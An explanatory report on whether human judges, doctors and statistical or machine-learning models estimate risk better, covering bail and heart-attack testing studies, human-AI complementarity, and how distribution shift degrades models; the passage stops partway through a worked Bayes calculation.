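# Human and Algorithmic Errors in Risk Assessment: Whether Each Can Cover the Other's Weakness When Conditions Change

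## The argument and the terms it needs

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a bad outcome is in a particular case, such as a defendant committing a new offence, a patient falling ill or a borrower defaulting. Judges, doctors and loan officers have always made these estimates in their heads. Statistical formulas and computer models now make them too, often about the same cases, and the person sees the model's estimate before deciding. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence that people estimate risk badly, and machine learning researchers have found that their models do badly on data unlike the data they were trained on. The conclusion that a person and a model deciding together would do better than either alone requires several claims beyond these two findings, and the evidence for some of those claims is much weaker than for others.

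### A judge with a score in the file

In four Utah counties, a judge makes the first decision about a newly arrested person from a file, without a hearing. The file contains the charges, a sworn paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal record the judge chooses to look up. The judge can release the defendant without bail, set low or high cash bail, or order the defendant held, which is uncommon. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial in which some of these files also contained a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges.

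The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, the PSA assigns points to each fact and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Developers use training data, meaning past cases with known outcomes, to work out how much weight each fact should get. The PSA's developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but APPR reports that they could use only about half. The other cases had incomplete records or involved people who had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe how those people would have behaved on release.

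The word "algorithm" covers several kinds of tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in the courts, find that most tools in use there resemble the PSA, which gives a weight to each of a short list of facts and adds them up. Machine-learning models fit a much more flexible function to the training data. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of many decision trees. The parole board in Pennsylvania has used one, and it is the only working example Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find in criminal justice. Large language models are different again, since a user can describe a case in words and ask for a probability. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses language models as forecasters that return a number between 0 and 1 with a few sentences of reasoning. One of its prompts instructs the model to err in the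 opposite direction from the human forecasters, which makes sense only if the aim is to combine the two.

### Ways of being right and wrong

The base rate is how common the outcome is in the population being judged. In the Utah trial, it varied widely between groups. Among defendants whom judges released without seeing a PSA, and whom the PSA would also have released, 9.8% had a new arrest or citation within two years. The figure was 23.1% among those for whom the judge set cash bail and the PSA also advised against simple release. When the base rate is low, accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is close to useless as a measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

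Researchers therefore usually report ranking accuracy, most often as the "area under the curve" (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. One systematic review found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Ignoring ties, tools with these values give the higher score to the defendant who did not reoffend in 27% to 36% of such pairs.

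Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the cases rated 30% have the outcome. This is separate from how well the model ranks cases. A model that assigns everyone the base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not rank anyone. If a well-calibrated model's probabilities are all halved, it ranks people as well as before but is no longer calibrated. Very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration, so most of what researchers know about these tools is how well they rank people.

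None of these figures shows the error profile, which is the pattern of cases a judge or a model gets wrong. Suppose a judge and a model are each right on 70 cases out of 100. If they fail on the same 30, no rule for choosing between their answers can get more than 70 right. If their failures never overlap, at least one of them is right on every case, so a perfect rule would get all 100 right. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much a judge and a model could gain by deciding together.

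### Predicting is one thing, deciding another

The PSA's scores mean the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for acting on them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which covers another trial of the PSA, at live bail hearings, describes a fixed formula that combines the scores with local resources and local tolerance for misbehaviour to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A jurisdiction can change its formula without changing the predictions. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that in April 2023 officials in that New Mexico county relabelled the highest-risk cells of their chart from "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions" to the top level of supervision, because the tool was never meant to recommend detention.

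A pretrial score estimates what will happen if the court releases the defendant without bail, but it doesn't show whether bail would help. Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants whom cash bail would keep from reoffending, those who would reoffend with or without it, those who would not reoffend in either case, and those whom bail would cause to offend. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups.

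In the Utah cases without a PSA, judges set cash bail against what the tool would have recommended 52.7% of the time. Some of those judges may have misjudged the risk, but others may have judged it exactly as the tool did and thought it warranted bail. The disagreement rate alone therefore cannot be used to count how often judges misjudged risk.

### Five premises

The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) have names for two arguments that policymakers use to justify automation. The "Awful Human Argument" holds that people decide badly and machines can do better, and the "Better Together Argument" that machines can improve human decisions. The version at issue here adds a claim about change. In full it has five premises:

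1. In stable conditions algorithms estimate risk more accurately than people.
2. Their accuracy falls when the data change.
3. People's accuracy falls less under the same change.
4. The two sets of errors differ enough, and recognisably enough, for some joint rule to beat both.
5. Real people and machines can carry out that rule.

In this report, a change in conditions means distribution shift, a difference between an algorithm's training data and the data it receives in use. A single case unlike anything in the training data is an out-of-distribution case. Practitioners already take distribution shift seriously. Severson and Ferguson note that the US association of pretrial agencies recommends retesting a risk tool every two to three years.

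Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. A model's decline in a new hospital doesn't show that the doctors there held up, since the patients may be new to them as well. Even if people do hold up better than the model, they may still be less accurate. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while people's falls from 65% to 63%, premises 1 to 3 are all true, but the model is the better judge both before and after the change. The argument for a joint decision then depends on finding particular cases in which the person should prevail.

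This is why premise 4 includes the word "recognisably". *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) turns the argument into a design, with a component that detects out-of-distribution cases and routes them to people. The paper acknowledges that such cases are scarce in historical data, so the component has few examples from which to learn where the model will fail. Another obstacle is identifying who is wrong when a person and a model disagree. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had people and language models judge the same items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The two were about equally accurate but wrong on different items, and a perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained more than ten percentage points over either. The selection rules the researchers tested gained nothing on average, because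 they could not identify which of the two was wrong on a given item.

Error correlation, the degree to which the person and the algorithm err in the same direction on the same cases, can also be high from the start. For example, a judge who relies heavily on the criminal record uses much the same information as the PSA.

Premise 5 concerns how people behave when they work with a model. A joint rule might pass unfamiliar cases from the model to a person (deferral) or let a person depart from the model's recommendation (override). Either can look excellent in theory, but people do not judge independently once they have seen a model's answer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who worked with a model's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors than unaided raters did, though the design does not establish that the suggestions were the cause.

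The conclusion could also be true for reasons other than these premises. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as $f(X)$, where $X$ is the recorded information, and the judge's as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. Here $U$ is relevant information that the machine lacks, such as a defendant's remorse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. A judge who uses $U$ well could improve on the machine even without distribution shift, so a successful human–machine team is not by itself evidence for premises 2 and 3.

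### Beating both

Complementarity means that the joint decision does better than the person alone and better than the algorithm alone. Writing $L$ for average error:

$$L_{\text{joint}} < \min(L_{\text{person}}, L_{\text{algorithm}})$$

Showing that a person with an algorithm beats a person alone is much easier than showing that the pair beats both the person and the algorithm. Someone who takes a better model's advice half the time will probably improve, but will still do worse than the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves "synergy" for beating both and cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

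An invented example in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) shows how a team can have a higher average error than either of its members alone. Doctors and an algorithm predict a grade for each patient, and the patients are split equally between two types. The figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 patients | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
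| Type 2 patients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| All patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The doctors' and the algorithm's errors are complementary, so always using whichever is more accurate on each type would bring the average error down to 0.425. The doctors lose this benefit because they trust themselves on type 1, where the algorithm is far better, and trust the algorithm on type 2, where they are better.

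*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task and dataset. A team that outperforms both its members on last year's patients has shown complementarity only for those patients, and could lose it if the data shift.

### Fitts's list and a later taxonomy

The habit of sorting tasks by who does them better goes back at least to 1951, when ten psychologists advised a US government board on the future of air traffic control. Their report, by Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, contains what engineers still call Fitts's list:

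| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, with smooth and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing much information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
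| Exercising judgement | |

The report by Fitts and colleagues already outlines premise 3. It credits people with the abilities "needed to deal with changing situations and unforeseen problems", and recommends giving them an important role wherever a system must be flexible. Fitts and colleagues acknowledged that some of this was little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build. Their caution was justified, because machine learning systems now routinely perceive patterns and generalise from examples.

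In the same report, the psychologists argued that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive over long quiet stretches, and that a monitor who has lost track of the situation cannot take over in an emergency. They wanted machines to monitor people instead. Users of the list tend to forget this warning, and in many present-day arrangements a person watches a model for the rare case in which it fails.

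Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, update the comparison for machine learning (the "ML" of the title). They divide a decision into four parts and list how people and models differ in each:

- **Task definition.** A model optimises one measurable target, often a stand-in for what matters, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for it. A person may pursue several aims at once.
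- **Input.** A doctor can see the patient. A model has a fixed set of recorded facts, but from far more cases than any doctor will meet.
- **Internal processing.** People reason about causes and can learn from very few examples, sometimes wrongly. Models extract statistical patterns from large datasets and suffer under distribution shift.
- **Output.** People give different answers to the same case on different days and have trouble putting calibrated numbers on their uncertainty. Standard models are consistent, though their stated uncertainty may be poorly calibrated too.

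The taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues covers only decisions that depend entirely on a prediction, and it uses "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably, which would not work for bail. It also distinguishes two ways of combining judgements: sending each case to either the human or the algorithm, and blending both answers on the same case. For the claim that people adapt better to out-of-distribution cases, Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Lake and colleagues, which is a general review of the gaps between human and machine abilities and did not test risk estimates before and after a shift.

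## How people and algorithms compare at estimating risk

Psychologists began testing the first premise, that algorithms estimate risk better than people in stable conditions, decades before courts or hospitals used machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which tallied twenty comparisons between professionals' predictions and those of statistical formulas. The predictions covered outcomes such as grades, parole violations and how psychiatric patients would fare after electroshock therapy. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer*, the formulas did at least as well as the professionals in all but one comparison, and Meehl was generous in counting that one in the professionals' favor.

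*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour, many more than the earlier tally. It compared "mechanical" prediction, in which a fixed procedure combines the facts of a case, with "clinical" prediction, in which a person combines them in their head. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The usual result was therefore a tie or a modest advantage for the formula. Experienced professionals did no better against the formula than inexperienced ones.

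The evidence on violence and reoffending was less clear-cut. Most people in the field believed that risk tools beat unaided judgement, but the quality of the evidence was uncertain, so Viljoen and colleagues reviewed nine earlier reviews in 2021. They followed this with *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a meta-analysis of 31 studies that directly compared the two, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgement did.

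Tools that estimate risk better than people do can still be fairly inaccurate. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment tools versus actuarial instruments* reports that 41% of the people whom violence tools classed as high-risk went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low-risk did not. Part of this gap comes from the base rate, because when few people commit violence, a "low risk" label is easier to get right than a "high risk" one.

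### Why people misjudge risk

People are inconsistent. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) report in *Noise* that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Software developers' estimates for the same job on two separate days differed by 71% on average. Professionals also disagree with each other. For example, some judges release far more defendants than colleagues with similar caseloads do.

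Inconsistency costs accuracy even if a judge is right on average. Suppose a judge's estimate is the true risk plus a constant bias $b$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is then

$$b^2 + \sigma^2$$

A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it has no $\sigma^2$ of this kind. It could have the same bias as the judge and still be more accurate.

People also neglect base rates. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it that wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. They then asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be about 50 false positives and one true positive, so the answer is about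 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer was 95%, which ignores how rare the disease is.

People give too much weight to vivid cues when they estimate risk. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) compared emergency doctors' decisions to test for a heart attack with a model's estimates of the risk. Chest pain raises the risk, but doctors overreacted to it. Patients who came in with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Doctors gave too little weight to old laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

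Finally, feedback on risk estimates is often scarce or slow. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and an emergency doctor may not hear about a patient who collapses two weeks later. Doctors still seem to learn from experience. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that those with more years of practice ordered fewer tests overall and matched them better to patients' risk. This is a correlation, since the hospital did not assign experience at random. Any such learning also took years, whereas a model can learn from hundreds of thousands of recorded outcomes at once.

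### How a crude formula can win

A formula can be crude and still predict better than a person with these weaknesses. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that even "improper" linear models predicted numerical outcomes better than people did. A linear model adds up weighted facts about a case, as the PSA does. It is proper if a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past data, and improper if the weights are set some other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal.

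His comparisons included the following, where each figure is a correlation between the predictions and what happened:

| What was predicted | People | Formula imitating the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
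| Later faculty ratings of students (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The "formula imitating the people" is a linear model fitted to the judges' predictions, without using the real outcomes. It reproduces the judges' opinions about what matters, including the mistaken ones, but applies them the same way every time, which was enough to make it more accurate than the judges. For the random weights, Dawes randomized only the size and gave each one the correct sign, so a higher test score always counted in a student's favour.

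Why do the exact weights matter so little? Take two standardised predictors with a correlation of $r$, and suppose the ideal weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$. The correlation between the ideal score and one that weights both equally is

$$\frac{(w_1+w_2)(1+r)}{\sqrt{(w_1^2+w_2^2+2r\,w_1w_2)(2+2r)}}$$

If the first predictor deserves twice the weight of the second and $r = 0.5$, this comes to 0.98, so the two scores put people in almost the same order. Fitting the weights to data can do slightly better, but with a small sample it also fits chance patterns in that sample, which is how equal weights could do better in two of the three rows above. A person only has to choose the facts and decide whether each one raises or lowers the score.

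Dawes's most quoted example predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026) retells the results in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. All 12 unhappy couples in the data argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, so the rule classified 40 of 42 couples correctly. The sample is tiny, however, and because the happiness and the counts describe the same period, the rule was describing these marriages more than forecasting them.

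### Bail in New York and the missing outcomes

Most of these early studies were small. Court and hospital records now allow comparisons over hundreds of thousands of real decisions, but they introduce the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict, and the decision-maker's choices determine which labels researchers can observe. The PSA's developers, for example, had no outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail.

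An algorithm can look better than it is when the records omit the failures a judge prevented by jailing defendants. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical files, 20 tell the judge in court that they intend to leave the state, and the judge jails them. Of the 80 released, eight fail to return. A model trained on those 80 will estimate a 10% risk for this type of file and recommend releasing all 100. If 12 of the jailed defendants would also have failed to return, the true rate is 20%, and the judge was right to treat the jailed group differently. The model looks more lenient than the judge and just as safe because its estimate leaves out those 12.

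In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and roughly 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model made up of many decision trees on the defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records. They tested it on cases left out of the training data but drawn from the same courts and years, so the study compared the judges and the model in stable conditions.

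Among the 1% of defendants whom the model considered riskiest, judges released 48.5%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, a rate calculated entirely from known outcomes. The judges had met the people they released, and whatever they saw in court had persuaded them to do so.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared whole release policies by using the fact that cases reach lenient and strict judges more or less at random. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can have the model pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of all 90 are on record, so the researchers know which failures to appear this would have prevented. They can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. The model reduced failures to appear by as much as the stricter judges did, while jailing slightly under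 half as many additional people. The method can only make a lenient judge's policy stricter, and it assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at using what they see in the courtroom.

The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation in which the model re-ranks every defendant. Following that ranking could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The researchers estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, then checked how far the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than the released ones. The figures still depend on a simulated best-case policy, so the comparison of lenient and strict judges is firmer evidence.

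Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Dawes's imitation exercise. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions and found that following the model gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The judges' departures from their usual policy, caused by a defendant's manner or their own mood, did more harm than good on average.

### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced the same problem in medicine. When a patient arrives in an emergency department with a possible heart attack, the doctor decides whether to order a test, either a stress test or a cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a tube into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. The study covers 246,265 visits to one highly ranked US hospital. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of them, so there are no test results for the rest.

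The researchers trained a model on 16,405 facts about each patient, then applied it to patients it had not seen to look for two kinds of mistake. The first was testing patients who had very little to gain. Among tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk, 1% needed treatment for a blockage, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers calculated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for good value.

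The other kind of mistake was sending home people who needed a test. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group. They may have missed the danger to the rest, or they may have had information that the model lacked. If Mullainathan and Obermeyer had assumed the model was right, they would have concluded that testing the other high-risk patients would reveal 2,738 blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors had found among the tested patients in the same data. That was implausible, and they could show why. Doctors had seen electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for some patients, but the main model did not include them. Adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients.

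The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients after they went home. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days exceeds 2%. Among untested patients in the top tenth of predicted risk, 15.6% had such an event. Doctors had not given some of the high-risk patients an ECG, a cheap test they normally order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. The rate in that group was 4.3%, still above the threshold, which suggests that doctors hadn't noticed the risk.

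A natural experiment gave more direct evidence. Some shifts of triage staff led to more testing than others, and patients don't choose which shift they arrive on. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no measurable difference to the health of patients in general, but it lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, for those the model placed at high risk.

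This is strong evidence that doctors make predictable mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model estimates risk better for every patient. Without the ECG, the model alone would have greatly overestimated the risk to patients whom doctors had chosen not to test. Doctors had information that the model lacked and used it well, but they still missed high-risk patients whom the model could identify.

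The study also complicates Dawes and Meehl's view that people lose to formulas partly because they make things too complicated. Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted increasingly complex models and found that the one that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted who actually had a blockage used 224. The doctors weighted the variables they used fairly sensibly but ignored many small clues that together mattered a lot. Dawes's formulas beat people by using a few facts consistently, but machine learning can also beat them by using many more facts than a person can keep in mind.

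### Lay people against COMPAS

The most prominent evidence against premise 1 comes from an experiment on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many US courts use. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, including their sex, age, charge and criminal record. They recruited 400 people through an online marketplace, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

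COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65.2% of these defendants, while the participants averaged a little under 63%. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67.0%, slightly above COMPAS. They also built a formula using only age and number of previous convictions, and it was as accurate as COMPAS.

A two-fact formula matched a complicated commercial product, as Dawes would have expected from the older research. The crowd's result is harder to apply to bail courts, because averaging 20 independent opinions removes most of the noise that makes individuals inaccurate, and no bail court has 20 judges voting on each defendant. The experiment also gave people unusual help by telling them after every answer whether they had been right. It also helped that close to half of the defendants had been rearrested, so someone who guessed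 "yes" about half the time was near the correct base rate.

Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, changed these conditions one at a time. With the original set-up, they got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. In three other datasets, the algorithms did better than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not get immediate feedback, which judges normally don't get either.

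People can predict risk badly when nobody tells them how rare an outcome is. Only about 11% of cases involved an arrest for a violent crime, but participants without feedback predicted this outcome far too often and were right about 60% of the time. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, which is no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime.

Lin and colleagues also varied how much participants knew about each defendant. People and algorithms ranked defendants about equally well when given a few facts, but a longer list of risk factors improved the algorithms' rankings much more than people's. Together, the two experiments suggest that lay people can match an algorithm when they have a short list of facts, constant feedback and a base rate near one half, conditions that are rare in real courts. But neither experiment used judges, and the descriptions left out everything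 a judge might learn by meeting a defendant.

### Diagnosis with questions and tests

In all the studies so far, the algorithm received a fixed set of facts. Systems built on large language models can also decide what to find out. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before it gives a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

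In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 study, physicians could not look anything up and got only 20% of the journal's cases right. Critics pointed out that doctors don't normally work that way. The 2026 study made the comparison fairer by letting physicians use reference materials, and the system still outperformed them by a wide margin, including on ordinary cases.

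The cases were simulated, however. Physicians and the system both asked questions and got answers drawn from a written record. Nobody examined a patient, noticed a grey complexion or had to manage a crowded ward at the same time. The task was also to name the right disease, which is related to estimating risk but different, because a system could name the correct disease most often and still be badly calibrated about how likely it was. After this study, it cannot be assumed that people are generally better at gathering information by asking questions. But the study does not measure how the two would compare at a bedside, where some information never reaches a written record.

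### Aims other than the predicted outcome

New York judges who depart from a model's recommendation, like those in Utah, may have judged the risk correctly but had other aims, such as letting a defendant keep a job.

This objection is easier to address in New York, because its rules narrow what judges are supposed to consider. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges there decide whether to detain people by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court. Judges could still care about other things in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other aims and found that the model's release policy could also reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and reduce racial disparities in who went to jail, so judges with those aims would also have preferred its choices.

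The economist Ashesh Rambachan designed a test of judges' predictions that does not require knowing what a judge wants. It allows a judge to weigh the harms of jail and of crime in any way, and to treat older and younger defendants differently, for example. Among defendants whom the judge has no reason to treat differently, a judge who predicts accurately should still release people who are less risky than those jailed. If the released defendants fail to appear in court more often than the jailed ones plausibly could have, no set of aims can explain the judge's choices. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that, in New York, the test found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share may be much higher, because the test catches only mistakes that no aims could explain. It may also be close to 20%, in which case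 most judges' disagreements with an algorithm could be about values.

The medical evidence is clearer that doctors misjudge risk. Doctors who are paid by the test or fear lawsuits might order too many tests while judging risk correctly, but that would not explain why the same hospital also failed to test people at high risk. If doctors ranked patients well and differed only in how cautious they were, shifts that tested less would mainly drop low-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that the lowest-testing shifts cut testing almost regardless of risk, by 87% among the lowest-risk patients and by 82% among the highest-risk ones.

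Some people reject prediction altogether as a basis for bail decisions. In an interview with Yale Scientific, Dressel praised a New York reform that let most people arrested for nonviolent offences go without bail regardless of their risk, and argued that courts should not take away anyone's liberty because of predicted risk before a fair trial. If she is right, bail courts should not base decisions on risk scores, however accurate, but her argument does not affect how accurate the scores are.

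### Information that experiments leave out

The other common objection is that these comparisons are unfair to people. A human judge's main advantage is being able to talk to the defendant and notice what no database records, and someone who only reads a paragraph about the defendant cannot do this. Meehl himself accepted that a person might know a rare and decisive fact, such as a broken leg, that should overrule a formula.

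Extra information helps only if people use it well, and often they don't. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against mechanical prediction when the evidence included interviews, which should have helped them most. The New York judges also saw defendants in person, which the model did not. But using ECGs improved the emergency doctors' decisions. An ECG has a known connection to heart disease that doctors can learn from textbooks, while judges have no such guide to interpreting their impression of someone's character from a brief hearing.

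Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way of finding out whether an expert knows something that a model doesn't. They start by sorting cases into groups that look alike to every model of a chosen type. In symbols, a group $S$ qualifies if, for every such model $f$, with $X$ the recorded facts and $Y$ the outcome,

$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

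where $\alpha$ is a small number. This means that, within the group, no model's predictions have more than a weak relationship with what happened. If a doctor's opinions within the group do track the outcomes, the doctor is adding something. It might be information missing from the data, or a pattern in the data that these models have failed to learn.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to the task of spotting a partly or fully collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The models were more accurate than the radiologists on average, as premise 1 implies. But for nearly 30% of the patients, whom the researchers could identify in advance, the radiologists' judgements could improve on the models' predictions.

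## How algorithms fail when the data change

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their bail model on defendants from the same courts and years as its training data, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested theirs on patients at the same hospital. A court or hospital that adopts a model often cannot be sure that new cases will resemble the training data, which come from the past and perhaps from other places. According to Premise 2, the model becomes less accurate when the new cases differ. How much accuracy falls, and whether ranking or calibration gets worse, depends on what has changed.

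### Three kinds of shift

The recorded facts about a person are $x$ and the outcome is $y$, with $y=1$ if the bad outcome happens. A model estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the outcome given the facts.

Covariate shift is a change in who turns up. The mix of facts changes, but people with the same facts carry the same risk as before:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \neq P_{\text{old}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

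Suppose a county with mostly older defendants adopts a bail tool from a city with mostly young ones. This is covariate shift if defendants of the same age and record are equally likely to miss court in either place. A model that had learned the right risk for every type of person would stay calibrated. Its AUC could still fall if the county's defendants were more alike and therefore harder to rank, but its risk estimates would still be right. Real models learn the risk well only for types of people who are common in the training data. If the new population contains many people of the rarer types, both ranking and calibration can get worse.

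Label shift is a change in the base rate. People who have the outcome look the same as before, and so do people who don't, but the proportions are different:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \neq P_{\text{old}}(y), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{old}}(x \mid y)$$

Label shift describes diseases better than crime. Flu causes much the same fever and cough in a bad winter as in a mild one, but more people have it. The AUC stays the same because it compares a random person who has the outcome with a random person who doesn't, and the makeup of each group hasn't changed. Label shift therefore mainly damages calibration.

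Concept shift is a change in the risk itself for people with the same recorded facts:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of an outcome given a person's features. For example, a drug conviction might predict a new arrest until the police stop arresting people for possession. Label shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$, but in such a regular way that a single correction undoes it. Researchers usually reserve "concept shift" for less regular changes, which damage calibration and also damage ranking unless people's risks stay in the same order.

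Most real changes are mixtures of these. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that the formal categories describe symptoms, and that developers should ask what changed in how the data were produced. Sometimes the change is too subtle to name. In one example Groh describes, researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The leading models' accuracy still dropped by 3% to 15% on the new sets.

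### A falling base rate

In a hypothetical hospital, 20% of patients have an infection, and a well-calibrated model gives some patients a 50% risk of having it. Among 1,000 patients, 200 are infected and 800 are not. The model gives the 50% score to 40 of the infected patients (20% of them) and 40 of the uninfected patients (5% of them). Half of the 80 patients with this score are infected, which matches the predicted risk.

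Now the base rate falls to 10%, so there are 100 infected patients and 900 others. Under label shift the same percentages apply, so 20 infected patients and 45 others get the score. Only 20 of these 65 patients, about 31%, are infected, but the model still gives each of them a risk of 50%.

The general calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' rule says that

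$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

A 50% risk is odds of 1, and a base rate of 20% is odds of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The middle term, which measures how strongly the facts point towards infection, must therefore be $1/0.25 = 4$. Label shift leaves that term alone. With the new base rate, the odds are

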